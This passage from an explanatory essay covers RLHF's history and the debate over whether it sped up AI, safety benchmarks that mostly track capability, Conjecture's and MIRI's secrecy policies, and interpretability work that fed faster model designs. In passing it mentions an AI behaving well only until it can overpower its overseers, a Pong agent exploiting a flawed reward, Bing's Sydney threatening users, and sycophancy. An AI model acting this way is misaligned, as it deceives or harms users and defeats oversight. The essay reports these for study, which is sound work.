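The reward model makes the method affordable because a person judges only a small sample of the behaviour and the model scores the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match systems trained on the true score. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced mixed results. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no score existed. They estimated that an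 Atari run cost about $36 in human labour, at the American minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

In one experiment, the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the start of training, and it captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. People therefore had to keep judging clips as the system's behaviour changed. Even then, the method rewards whatever people rate highly, which may not be what is good for them.

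Other researchers had been publishing on learning from human ratings for years, and Christiano and colleagues credit papers from 2012 and 2014 with the same basic approach. Their 2017 paper added evidence that the approach worked with modern neural networks and little human feedback. If the paper was hazardous, it was mostly what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because it showed other laboratories that an existing method was worth building.

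### From robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, wanted to apply the method to language models. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI finished a first version in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products. He left at the start of 2021.

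*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they made InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of other story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

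Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered a further 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to score well with the reward model.

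The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic output. The training had made the model better at doing what its user wanted, which also helps malicious users.

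The two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers had. They presented this as good news for safety, because developers may refuse to adopt a safety method that makes their models perform much worse, a loss known as an "alignment tax". But the same result means that a developer who reads the paper can get a more useful model for about 2% more computation, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency if performance is measured by people's preferences. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of language skills, though Ouyang and colleagues reduced most of these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the last step of training.

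ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) announced that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying model had finished training early that year, so the new parts were mostly the fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and a free chat page. Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then.

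OpenAI built ChatGPT "with billions from Microsoft", according to Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*, and Microsoft and Google were soon competing to put chatbots into their products. Nielsen (2025) writes in *ASI existential risk* that RLHF was crucial to the launch because earlier chatbots had often been offensive, and that ChatGPT's success helped start a "furious race" towards superhuman AI.

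### Christiano's defence and his critics

Critics argue that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models to the public, which led investors to fund larger models and left less time to solve the control problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

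Christiano answered that others would soon have done the same work. The team that built ChatGPT under John Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought it would have developed RLHF or something equally good. If nobody had adopted RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would have been that simpler tricks worked just as well. Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman was himself concerned about safety, and might have avoided the method if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Habryka also knew of no other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

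Another reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science. He is right, but his reply supports both sides, because an earlier start that helped safety research would also have helped the companies selling chatbots.

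He also thinks the effect on timing was small. In a footnote added long after he published the essay, he made a "wild guess" that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He estimated one to four weeks for the whole release of ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16.

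Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement than these numbers suggest. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT could plausibly have raised it by $10 billion, or 2–5%, which he thought would bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer. Habryka then multiplied the effect by three to five, because he expected this money to go more directly into building such systems than most AI investment does. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the competition between companies far more. A third participant thought the investment total was much too high and guessed that the largest companies would invest about $50 billion between them. None of these figures came from a tested model. Estimates in weeks also leave out something that worried Habryka at least as much, which was that ChatGPT had drawn in more competitors,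 including two very large companies that he considered less careful than the existing leaders.

The third part of the defence is that safety research needed RLHF as a base. Before 2017, Christiano writes, most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in the deeper problems with this approach. For example, people can't reliably judge the consequences of an action they don't understand, and a system might behave well only until it can overpower its overseers. Researchers had proposed remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. These remedies use the same basic methods as RLHF, and Christiano thought nobody could test them, or show sceptics that the problems were real, without building the basic version first.

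In the discussion, Christiano conceded much of this. Most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. He called it the most compelling argument against the value of his work that safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. This argument weakens the claim that an early start was necessary, but not the claim that safety researchers eventually needed RLHF.

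Christiano also argues that delay would have had drawbacks. If chatbots had remained clumsy, people would have kept underestimating the models behind them, then invested faster once they noticed how capable the models were. He would rather reach transformative AI through $10 billion training runs than $1 billion ones, because a developer that spends less has more room to increase its spending suddenly. He also expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. One reader objected that better systems are just as useful to reckless people. The argument also depends on nobody using the extra time to agree on limits.

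### Evidence that could decide the dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how well a chatbot would have done without the reinforcement learning. Christiano wrote that imitating human examples "works nearly as well". OpenAI's own experiment is evidence against this, because contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model that had only learned to imitate demonstrations. That is a clear advantage, although a preference rate measures how often people found one answer better, not how much better they found it.

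Christiano pointed to a different comparison, between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained only the later model with a reward model, and in tests he had seen, the difference was real but modest. Readers commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. The earlier model had also learned from human feedback, by training on the outputs that reviewers rated highest, and the later one may have differed in its data or in other ways.

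In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that called itself Sydney and soon began insulting and threatening users. The release looked like a natural experiment, because an outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained the chatbot without RLHF. Habryka relied on that guess and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. One participant thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in a way other models without RLHF did not. Another pointed out that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it. If so, the tests Christiano relied on could miss most of RLHF's commercial value.

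Researchers could get better evidence by training the same underlying model both ways, having hostile users test both versions, and comparing how often each produces output that embarrasses its owner. Internal records could show whether laboratories with no ties to OpenAI's safety researchers had begun similar projects before November 2022, which would test the claim that RLHF was coming anyway. The success of the free chat page is harder to separate from that of the training because OpenAI launched them together.

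The available evidence suggests that RLHF probably mattered to the product, as the critics say, and brought powerful AI forward by weeks or a few months at most, as Christiano says. But the dispute is mainly about building and selling ChatGPT, and only partly about publishing research. If OpenAI had kept its papers secret and launched the same chatbot, Microsoft and Google would still have seen 100 million people use it. Secrecy would have made it harder for them to catch up, but nobody in the discussion tried to estimate how much harder.

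### Can measurement separate safety from capability?

Researchers would not have to rely on guesses like these if they could measure how much a piece of work adds to safety and how much to capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the standard safety benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare models, can measure safety separately from capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as one in safety.

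They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable of any two models always scored as safer.

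For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
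| MT-Bench | Answering well in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

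Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. A company can raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then report the gain as progress on safety. The more capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more that would help someone build a weapon, so greater capability does not always make a model safer.

Verbal arguments about which topics count as safety research predicted the results badly. Even two measures of the same property can differ sharply in how closely they correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as a model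 becomes more accurate, so a more capable model gets a better score even if it is no better calibrated. Ren and colleagues therefore want researchers to report this correlation for every new safety benchmark and to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves.

The weaker correlations call for some caution because the sample is 26 models, many of them closely related. In a sample of that size, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction could easily arise by chance. Correlations also change as models change. Ren and colleagues think some older tests of robustness to misleading inputs measured something separate from capability in earlier models, but scores on those tests now mostly follow capability.

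MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two benchmarks closest to what RLHF trains for, are among those whose scores correlate with capability. These correlations show that more capable models tend to please people more, but not that training a model to please people makes it more capable, so they don't establish that RLHF was capabilities research. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to testing whether such training increases capability when they held model size fixed, and InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests fell.

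By that measure, RLHF was safety work with hardly any effect on capability, but it helped produce the most successful AI product up to that time. Benchmarks could not have revealed the harm its critics describe, which came through sales and investment. Work that scores well on Ren and colleagues' criterion may carry the same risk. They would count resistance to jailbreaks as a suitable target for safety research because it does not improve with capability, but companies that sell chatbots to the public want it too.

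Nielsen proposes asking instead whether a piece of work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds up governance and defences elsewhere in society. RLHF fails this test, as does most alignment research that a company would pay for. Nielsen accepts this because he thinks the main danger is the power that advanced AI gives to whoever has it, whether or not the system stays under control. For someone who mainly fears a rogue AI, the test excludes too much. A method for controlling AI reduces that danger only if the developers of the most capable models adopt it, and they adopted RLHF quickly because it made their products better.

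## Conjecture's secrecy policy, 2022

Christiano and his critics argued about RLHF after the papers were out. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, wanted to settle such questions before anyone published, and in July 2022 it put its internal secrecy rules online. Its head, Connor Leahy, had once favored openness. As a student in 2019, he built a set-up in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, which tried to reproduce GPT-3 and gave its models away.

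Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers one kind of exfohazard, knowledge that speeds up progress in AI capabilities. It excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture published the rules so that others could hold the company to them, and because it thought organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely.

### Why alignment work might produce dangerous findings

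Conjecture assumed that some of its employees would come across such knowledge, because people who study alignment sometimes notice ways to make a system more capable. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, had made a fuller argument on its behalf in *2018 update* (2018), using two analogies.

The first is interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and the errors can build up. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through each calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. This is useful, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If insights about alignment are like this, researchers should spread them as widely as possible.

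The second is probability theory. It was central to how people discovered machine learning, although it can't sort pictures of cats by itself and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. An alignment insight of this kind might lead to more capable AI five or ten years later, by a route nobody foresaw.

Soares thought it very difficult to predict which kind a given insight would be, and concluded that MIRI should delay releasing its results, possibly for a very long time. He acknowledged that the danger is smaller if advanced AI is close, because nobody would have time to develop the insight. He didn't estimate how often the second case occurs, and alignment researchers still disagree about whether most of their ideas help capabilities at all.

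### The rules

Conjecture gave its staff five examples of what to keep secret. Three were obvious: code that trains networks faster, a new technique for training them faster, and a theory that leads to such techniques. The other two were that Conjecture used a published technique to train networks faster, and that it was interested in such a technique. Both are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense.

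Every project gets one of three levels of disclosure:

| Level | Who may know | Main restriction | What it takes to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | They may discuss it only with each other, apart from agreed exceptions | To make it private, every member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation | No papers or forum posts | To make it public, every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
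| Public | Anyone | Staff should use discretion | |

Conjecture applied the levels to whole projects because its staff could keep track of a few projects more easily than hundreds of ideas. This meant hiding some harmless material. Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed the people or groups who knew about it and any facts they could share more widely. Conjecture admitted that such a list was a minor security risk.

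One person, the infohazard coordinator, knows about every secret and private project. Leahy took this role and was to advise staff in doubtful cases and, as head of the company, keep track of its work. The rules name three colleagues to succeed him, in order. Another version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), lists successors by position instead, from the chief executive down to the research leads.

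Everyone else learns only what they need to know. Conjecture justified this by calculating that if each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If each person's chance is 99%, the result is 74%, and if it is 90%, the result is 4%. Conjecture had fewer than 30 people. Leahy (2024) wrote in *Conjecture* that it had grown from 7 people to 20 in two years. At 95% each, the chance that everyone keeps all the secrets is 70% for 7 people and 36% for 20.

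Dividing people into projects limits what each of them can give away, though it doesn't make them more discreet. Suppose 30 people, not counting the coordinator, work in six groups of five, and each group has its own secret. If each person has a 5% chance of leaking, any one secret has a 77% chance of being kept, but the chance that nothing leaks is still 21%. The calculation treats leaks as independent, which is doubtful in a small company where everyone works under the same pressures.

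### An imagined finding

Suppose a Conjecture researcher is working on a public project about how a small neural network stores facts. She notices that one change to the training procedure lets the network reach the same score with a third less computation. She hasn't tried the change on a large network.

Under the rules, she should take this privately to her project leader or to Leahy before mentioning it to colleagues. She could discuss it normally if she thought it useful for alignment and very unlikely to improve capabilities, but a saving of a third is too large to qualify. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy must give a reason if he refuses. He and the project leader go through what the project covers, where the information already exists, who knows it and who should, and which level it should have. They create an access document listing who may see the information,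 and move her notes to a folder that only those people can open. The group should then discuss the finding in person where possible and write little down.

She then wants an engineer to help her test the change on a larger network. She raises this with the project leader and tells the other members, who may object. If someone objects, Leahy decides. If nobody does, he can still veto the engineer, though he is supposed to do so only if he has private information that counts against the choice.

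Suppose a researcher from another organisation asks a Conjecture employee at a conference what she is working on. She can describe her public projects and add that Conjecture has others it doesn't discuss. Later, at an informal gathering, someone describes an idea almost identical to one of those undisclosed projects. She can listen, but she can't respond without first getting permission, even if she will never meet this person again. Conjecture calls the resulting delay "a feature and not a bug".

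An employee who lets a detail slip must tell the project leader and Leahy before going back to the people who heard it. Together they decide whether to ask those people to keep it secret, since asking could reveal that the detail matters. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, especially in the first few months, but to dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its leaders. Leahy judges whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knows the secret may see how he decided. If he is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession judges him. The company might also bring in outside reviewers. Conjecture told its staff to treat anything public as permanently public.

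Suppose the test on a larger network shows that the saving disappears. The finding is harmless, and publishing it would spare others the effort. The researcher must first persuade Leahy and every member of the project to make it private, then get every member to agree to publish it, and then persuade most of the outside reviewers. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, as reviewers.

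This procedure reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the person who most underrates a release can block it. If a result has a true value of +1 and people make the same random errors as in the example of the curse, each person favours releasing it 84% of the time, but a group of five is unanimous only 42% of the time, and a group of ten 18%. A group of five would almost never release a result with a value of −1. Conjecture meant its rules to be cautious, but they would often block beneficial releases if most secret projects turn out like the +1 example.

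When the policy came out, one reader pointed out that a secret gets harder to release as more people learn it. Another expected the outside reviewers to take months over what should take days, and proposed deadlines for the coordinator, such as two days to decide whether someone may join a secret project. The second reader also thought Leahy would find it hard to plan if he alone knew all the company's secrets, and suggested telling them to one other person.

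### MIRI and Anthropic

MIRI had adopted a simpler rule in 2018. Most of its results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the rule applied to its research overall, although at least one researcher who joined later arranged to keep his work public by default.

Soares gave a reason for secrecy that is absent from Conjecture's policy. He and his colleagues had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, because they might later have to publish them. When MIRI held retreats where everything said would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. MIRI therefore wanted people to share ideas inside the organisation first and worry about publication later. Conjecture restricted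 what colleagues could tell each other, so its researchers had to worry about disclosure before sharing ideas even internally.

Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim an AI at a goal, and few people used its results, such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Explaining half-finished ideas took time that MIRI preferred to spend on research. If MIRI waited, it could also judge better what to release and to whom, though Soares conceded that others might duplicate the work in the meantime.

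He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out working with them. It would get less criticism from visitors and scholars elsewhere, and donors would see less of what they were paying for. He still predicted that secrecy would speed up the research considerably. His evidence was what researchers said about their own thinking, but a group may feel freer in private only because the people who would have disagreed are absent.

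Anthropic has said much less about how it decides what to publish. In an online discussion in 2023, a reader asked whether the company should hold back some alignment research as well as capabilities research, since RLHF had served both purposes. An Anthropic employee replied that the company does not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to describe in detail what Anthropic considers safe, so outsiders can't check how it weighs benefits against risks. The company also redacts sensitive details, for example about training methods, from the risk reports it publishes under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

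### What secrecy does inside an organisation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture, at first supported norms of this kind. By 2023 he thought people should use them only in exceptional cases, such as a completely new technique that makes training 100 times faster. He bases his objections on how he saw such norms work in practice, but does not single out Conjecture.

Millidge objects most of all to the loss of feedback. If people keep an idea secret, nobody can tell them that it is old or wrong. They also have little reason to spend days searching the literature for an idea they don't intend to use. Millidge writes that people often told him they had ideas they considered extremely hazardous, and that when he learned what these were, he recognised methods that had been in print for years with mixed results. Finding no paper on an idea is also weak evidence that it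 is new, because researchers rarely manage to publish failures, and several doctoral students may have tried it and given up.

His evidence is anecdotal. He doesn't say how many such secrets he heard, and people may have been more willing to tell him the weak ones. But MIRI's history fits his account. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. Conjecture's procedure also does little to catch such errors. Leahy and a project leader don't have to ask whether an idea works when they assign it a level, and they might discover that it is old only when they consider where the information already exists.

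Secrecy also gives people status they may not deserve. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Millidge compares this to a market in which no one can bet against an overpriced asset. Conjecture foresaw part of this problem and told staff that access to a secret was no sign of rank, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't. However, its chief executive knew every secret, so access did follow rank at the top of the company.

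People who can't tell colleagues what they are doing lose the chance to think aloud and get help. Millidge saw this cause isolation and friction, and he asks why an organisation would hire people it doesn't trust. Conjecture answered that even trustworthy people make mistakes, and that the risk grows with the number of people. It still worried about isolation, because most of its employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their coworkers and talked mostly about work. Lonely or anxious people are also more likely to reveal secrets. The company considered giving everyone some work they could discuss, or letting one trusted friend know the outline of a secret project, but promised neither. It also said it should generally avoid employing people who find it hard to keep secrets.

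A small circle of trusted experts could review secret ideas, but Millidge expects requests to overwhelm it. It would also exclude the people most likely to help. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and would have discovered nothing if physics had circulated only among professors at a few elite universities. Most people who have advanced machine learning since 2012 weren't experts in it then. Capabilities researchers learn from each other's work and get quick results from experiments, so alignment researchers who hide their ideas fall further behind.

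Finally, leaders can abuse secrecy. They can justify a decision with reasons they say are too dangerous to reveal, keep employees from comparing notes about bad behaviour, or threaten whistleblowers. Conjecture's rules offer some protection because they cover only capabilities and exclude threats to the company's reputation. But an employee outside a secret project can't check whether it belongs there, and the coordinator who approves such projects also judges leaks. Millidge describes what could go wrong and doesn't accuse anyone by name.

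### Millidge's four conditions

Millidge would let people call an idea hazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it meets all of these conditions:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. It isn't already reasonably well known in the field.
4. It has no implications for safety and is useful purely for capabilities.

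The imagined finding might meet the first condition, because it saves a third of the computation and most of the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested each saved less than half. It fails the second, because the researcher has tried it only on a small network. She doesn't yet know whether it meets the third, and the quickest way to find out is to ask specialists. It probably fails the fourth, because the change came from a study of how networks store facts and may reveal something about how they do it. Millidge would therefore let her discuss the finding freely, but Conjecture would immediately make it secret.

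The researcher can't meet the second condition without running large experiments, which is capabilities research, and she needs help to run them. If she asks for help openly and the method works, everyone she asked will already know about it by the time she learns that it works. She could keep the idea within a small group for a few weeks while they search the literature and test it. This would give her much of the feedback Millidge wants, but she would miss chance comments from strangers.

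The fourth condition is too strict. Almost any method from alignment research has some bearing on safety, so hardly any could qualify, however much it helped capabilities, and RLHF never could have. Weighing a method's differential effect requires knowing how much it helps safety and how much it helps capabilities, but under this condition even a small safety benefit rules the method out before the two are compared.

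### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had commented on a draft of Conjecture's policy, accepted that Millidge's conditions might have improved matters where Millidge worked, but objected to them as a general standard. He thought that before asking whether an idea "is" hazardous, one should ask exactly what a person is deciding to say, to whom, and in what context.

He assumes that the route to much more powerful AI involves a major change of approach. Somebody has probably proposed the right change already, and few people noticed. If an unknown person repeats the proposal, little happens, because unknown people make such claims all the time. But it may have a large effect if a leading scientist makes it in a keynote lecture, or if someone publishes it with code that anyone can run.

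On this view, the researcher in the example has several decisions to make. She could ask a specialist whether anyone has tried something similar, which would reveal little. She could describe the effect in a paper about how networks store facts, without highlighting the saving. Releasing finished code with a chart of the saving would be the riskiest option. Conjecture's levels don't separate these cases well, though it does advise staff to be more careful around executives, influential people and engineers who work on capabilities.

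Byrnes also rejects the requirement that an idea already work at scale. He imagines a world with aircraft but no rockets. Early rocket parts would not make aircraft faster, and no rocket would fly for years, but each part would bring spaceflight closer. He thinks the most hazardous AI research may be theoretical neuroscience, where people build unimpressive models of the brain that could one day fit together. His point is sound if AI progress depends on a similar change of approach. But it makes the danger almost impossible to test, so anyone who relies on it is open to Millidge's complaint about claims that nobody can check.

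Byrnes would replace the fourth condition by asking whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish the idea anyway before AI becomes transformative. If they are, an alignment researcher can often work on something else until they do, even if the idea has some value for safety. The researcher loses little by waiting if the idea turns out to be wrong. This approach assumes that the researcher has other important work to do, and that safety research doesn't need the idea early, which was one of the points in dispute over RLHF.

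Byrnes attributed part of the disagreement to their different jobs. As he understood it, Conjecture wanted to be ahead of everyone else in some aspects of capabilities, whereas his own research mostly didn't require that. Stopping engineers from discussing their work does more harm to a company that needs to build strong systems than to a researcher who doesn't.

### The policies by 2026

Conjecture hoped others would copy its rules. By its own account, many people expressed support, but by mid-2023 no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy. Around the same time, a commenter who considered Leahy a friend thought the company's research lacked rigour, and listed its restrictive information policy as a possible cause, along with the problems of a new company and the difficulty of the subject. Outsiders can't tell these causes apart, since the policy forbids disclosing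 even the number of secret projects.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. The published rules cover the coordinator's departure but not the company's closure, and they don't specify who may now release the information that former employees still hold.

MIRI announced in late 2020 that the research it had begun under its nondisclosure rule was progressing more slowly than it had hoped. By 2024 it had turned mainly to policy work and public communication, which it has to publish to have any effect. In 2025, for example, it published its estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. The slow progress counts against Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up the work. It doesn't prove that secrecy failed, because the problems were very hard and there was no comparable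 group working in the open. Because most of the results stayed private, other researchers can't easily learn from what went wrong.

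## Publishing interpretability research, 2022 to 2026

Conjecture expected that people who study alignment would sometimes stumble on ways to make AI more capable. The best-documented example comes from interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic who hoped to make AI safer published a study of how language models continue a repeated pattern. Nine months later, a group based mainly at Stanford University used tests inspired by that study to design a faster kind of language model.

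### Induction heads

A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its central component is attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and brings in information from those that match best. A model has many attention heads, each of which makes this comparison differently.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a good guess for the next word is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. Two heads in different layers produce this guess. The first adds to every token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it came after "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head, the induction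 head, finds the token that came after the first "cat" and makes it more likely as the next word. This rule, A B … A → B, works even for random tokens that the model never saw together in training.

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, which lets it pick up a task from a few examples. They followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, in-context learning improved suddenly, just as the induction heads formed. When they changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they called their evidence as a whole preliminary.

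Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of disabling the induction heads in three models that were learning artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to learn.

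Olsson and colleagues wrote that they hoped people who understood the structures behind a model's outputs could correct safety problems and anticipate new ones. The sudden improvement interested them because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

### From a finding to a design

Attention is expensive for long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this cost. They read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size, the state:

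*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ the state and *y*ᵢ the output, and the model learns the four matrices in training. Generating each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But in 2022 these models still predicted text worse than transformers did.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They justified the choice by citing the claim that the ability to pass such tests explains most in-context learning. In the induction test, a special marker appears once within a series of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2".

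| Two-layer model | Induction test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that two existing state-space designs, Gated State Spaces and S4D, could neither remember what came after a particular event nor compare tokens across a text. They gave H3 a component for each task. One part of the H3 layer keeps the most recent tokens, another can hold a value for the rest of the text, and the layer compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of these parts and the current input. If "3" comes straight after "a", the layer stores the "3" and outputs it when "a" appears again. An induction head does the same job by a different mechanism.

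They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

A transformer, with attention in every layer, scored 20.6. H3 alone closed most of the gap, so the tests had measured something that mattered for real text. But the older design, which had nearly failed the induction test, also beat the transformer once it had two attention layers. H3 was only 0.2 points better than the older design when both had that little attention to do the recall.

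The largest H3 hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 5.4 on a large mixed collection of text, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size (lower is better). A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text 1.5 times as fast as a similar transformer after a prompt of 512 tokens, and 2.4 times as fast after 1,536. Interpretability research contributed to the hybrids' quality, but their speed comes from the state-space approach, which is older than the work on induction heads.

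In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues tried to do without attention. Several of them had worked on H3. Their design, Hyena, generalises H3 by allowing more rounds of the same two operations, carrying information forward and multiplying. They also made the tests harder, because a short text with few distinct tokens can hide a weakness. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. The designs that did best on such tests also predicted ordinary text best.

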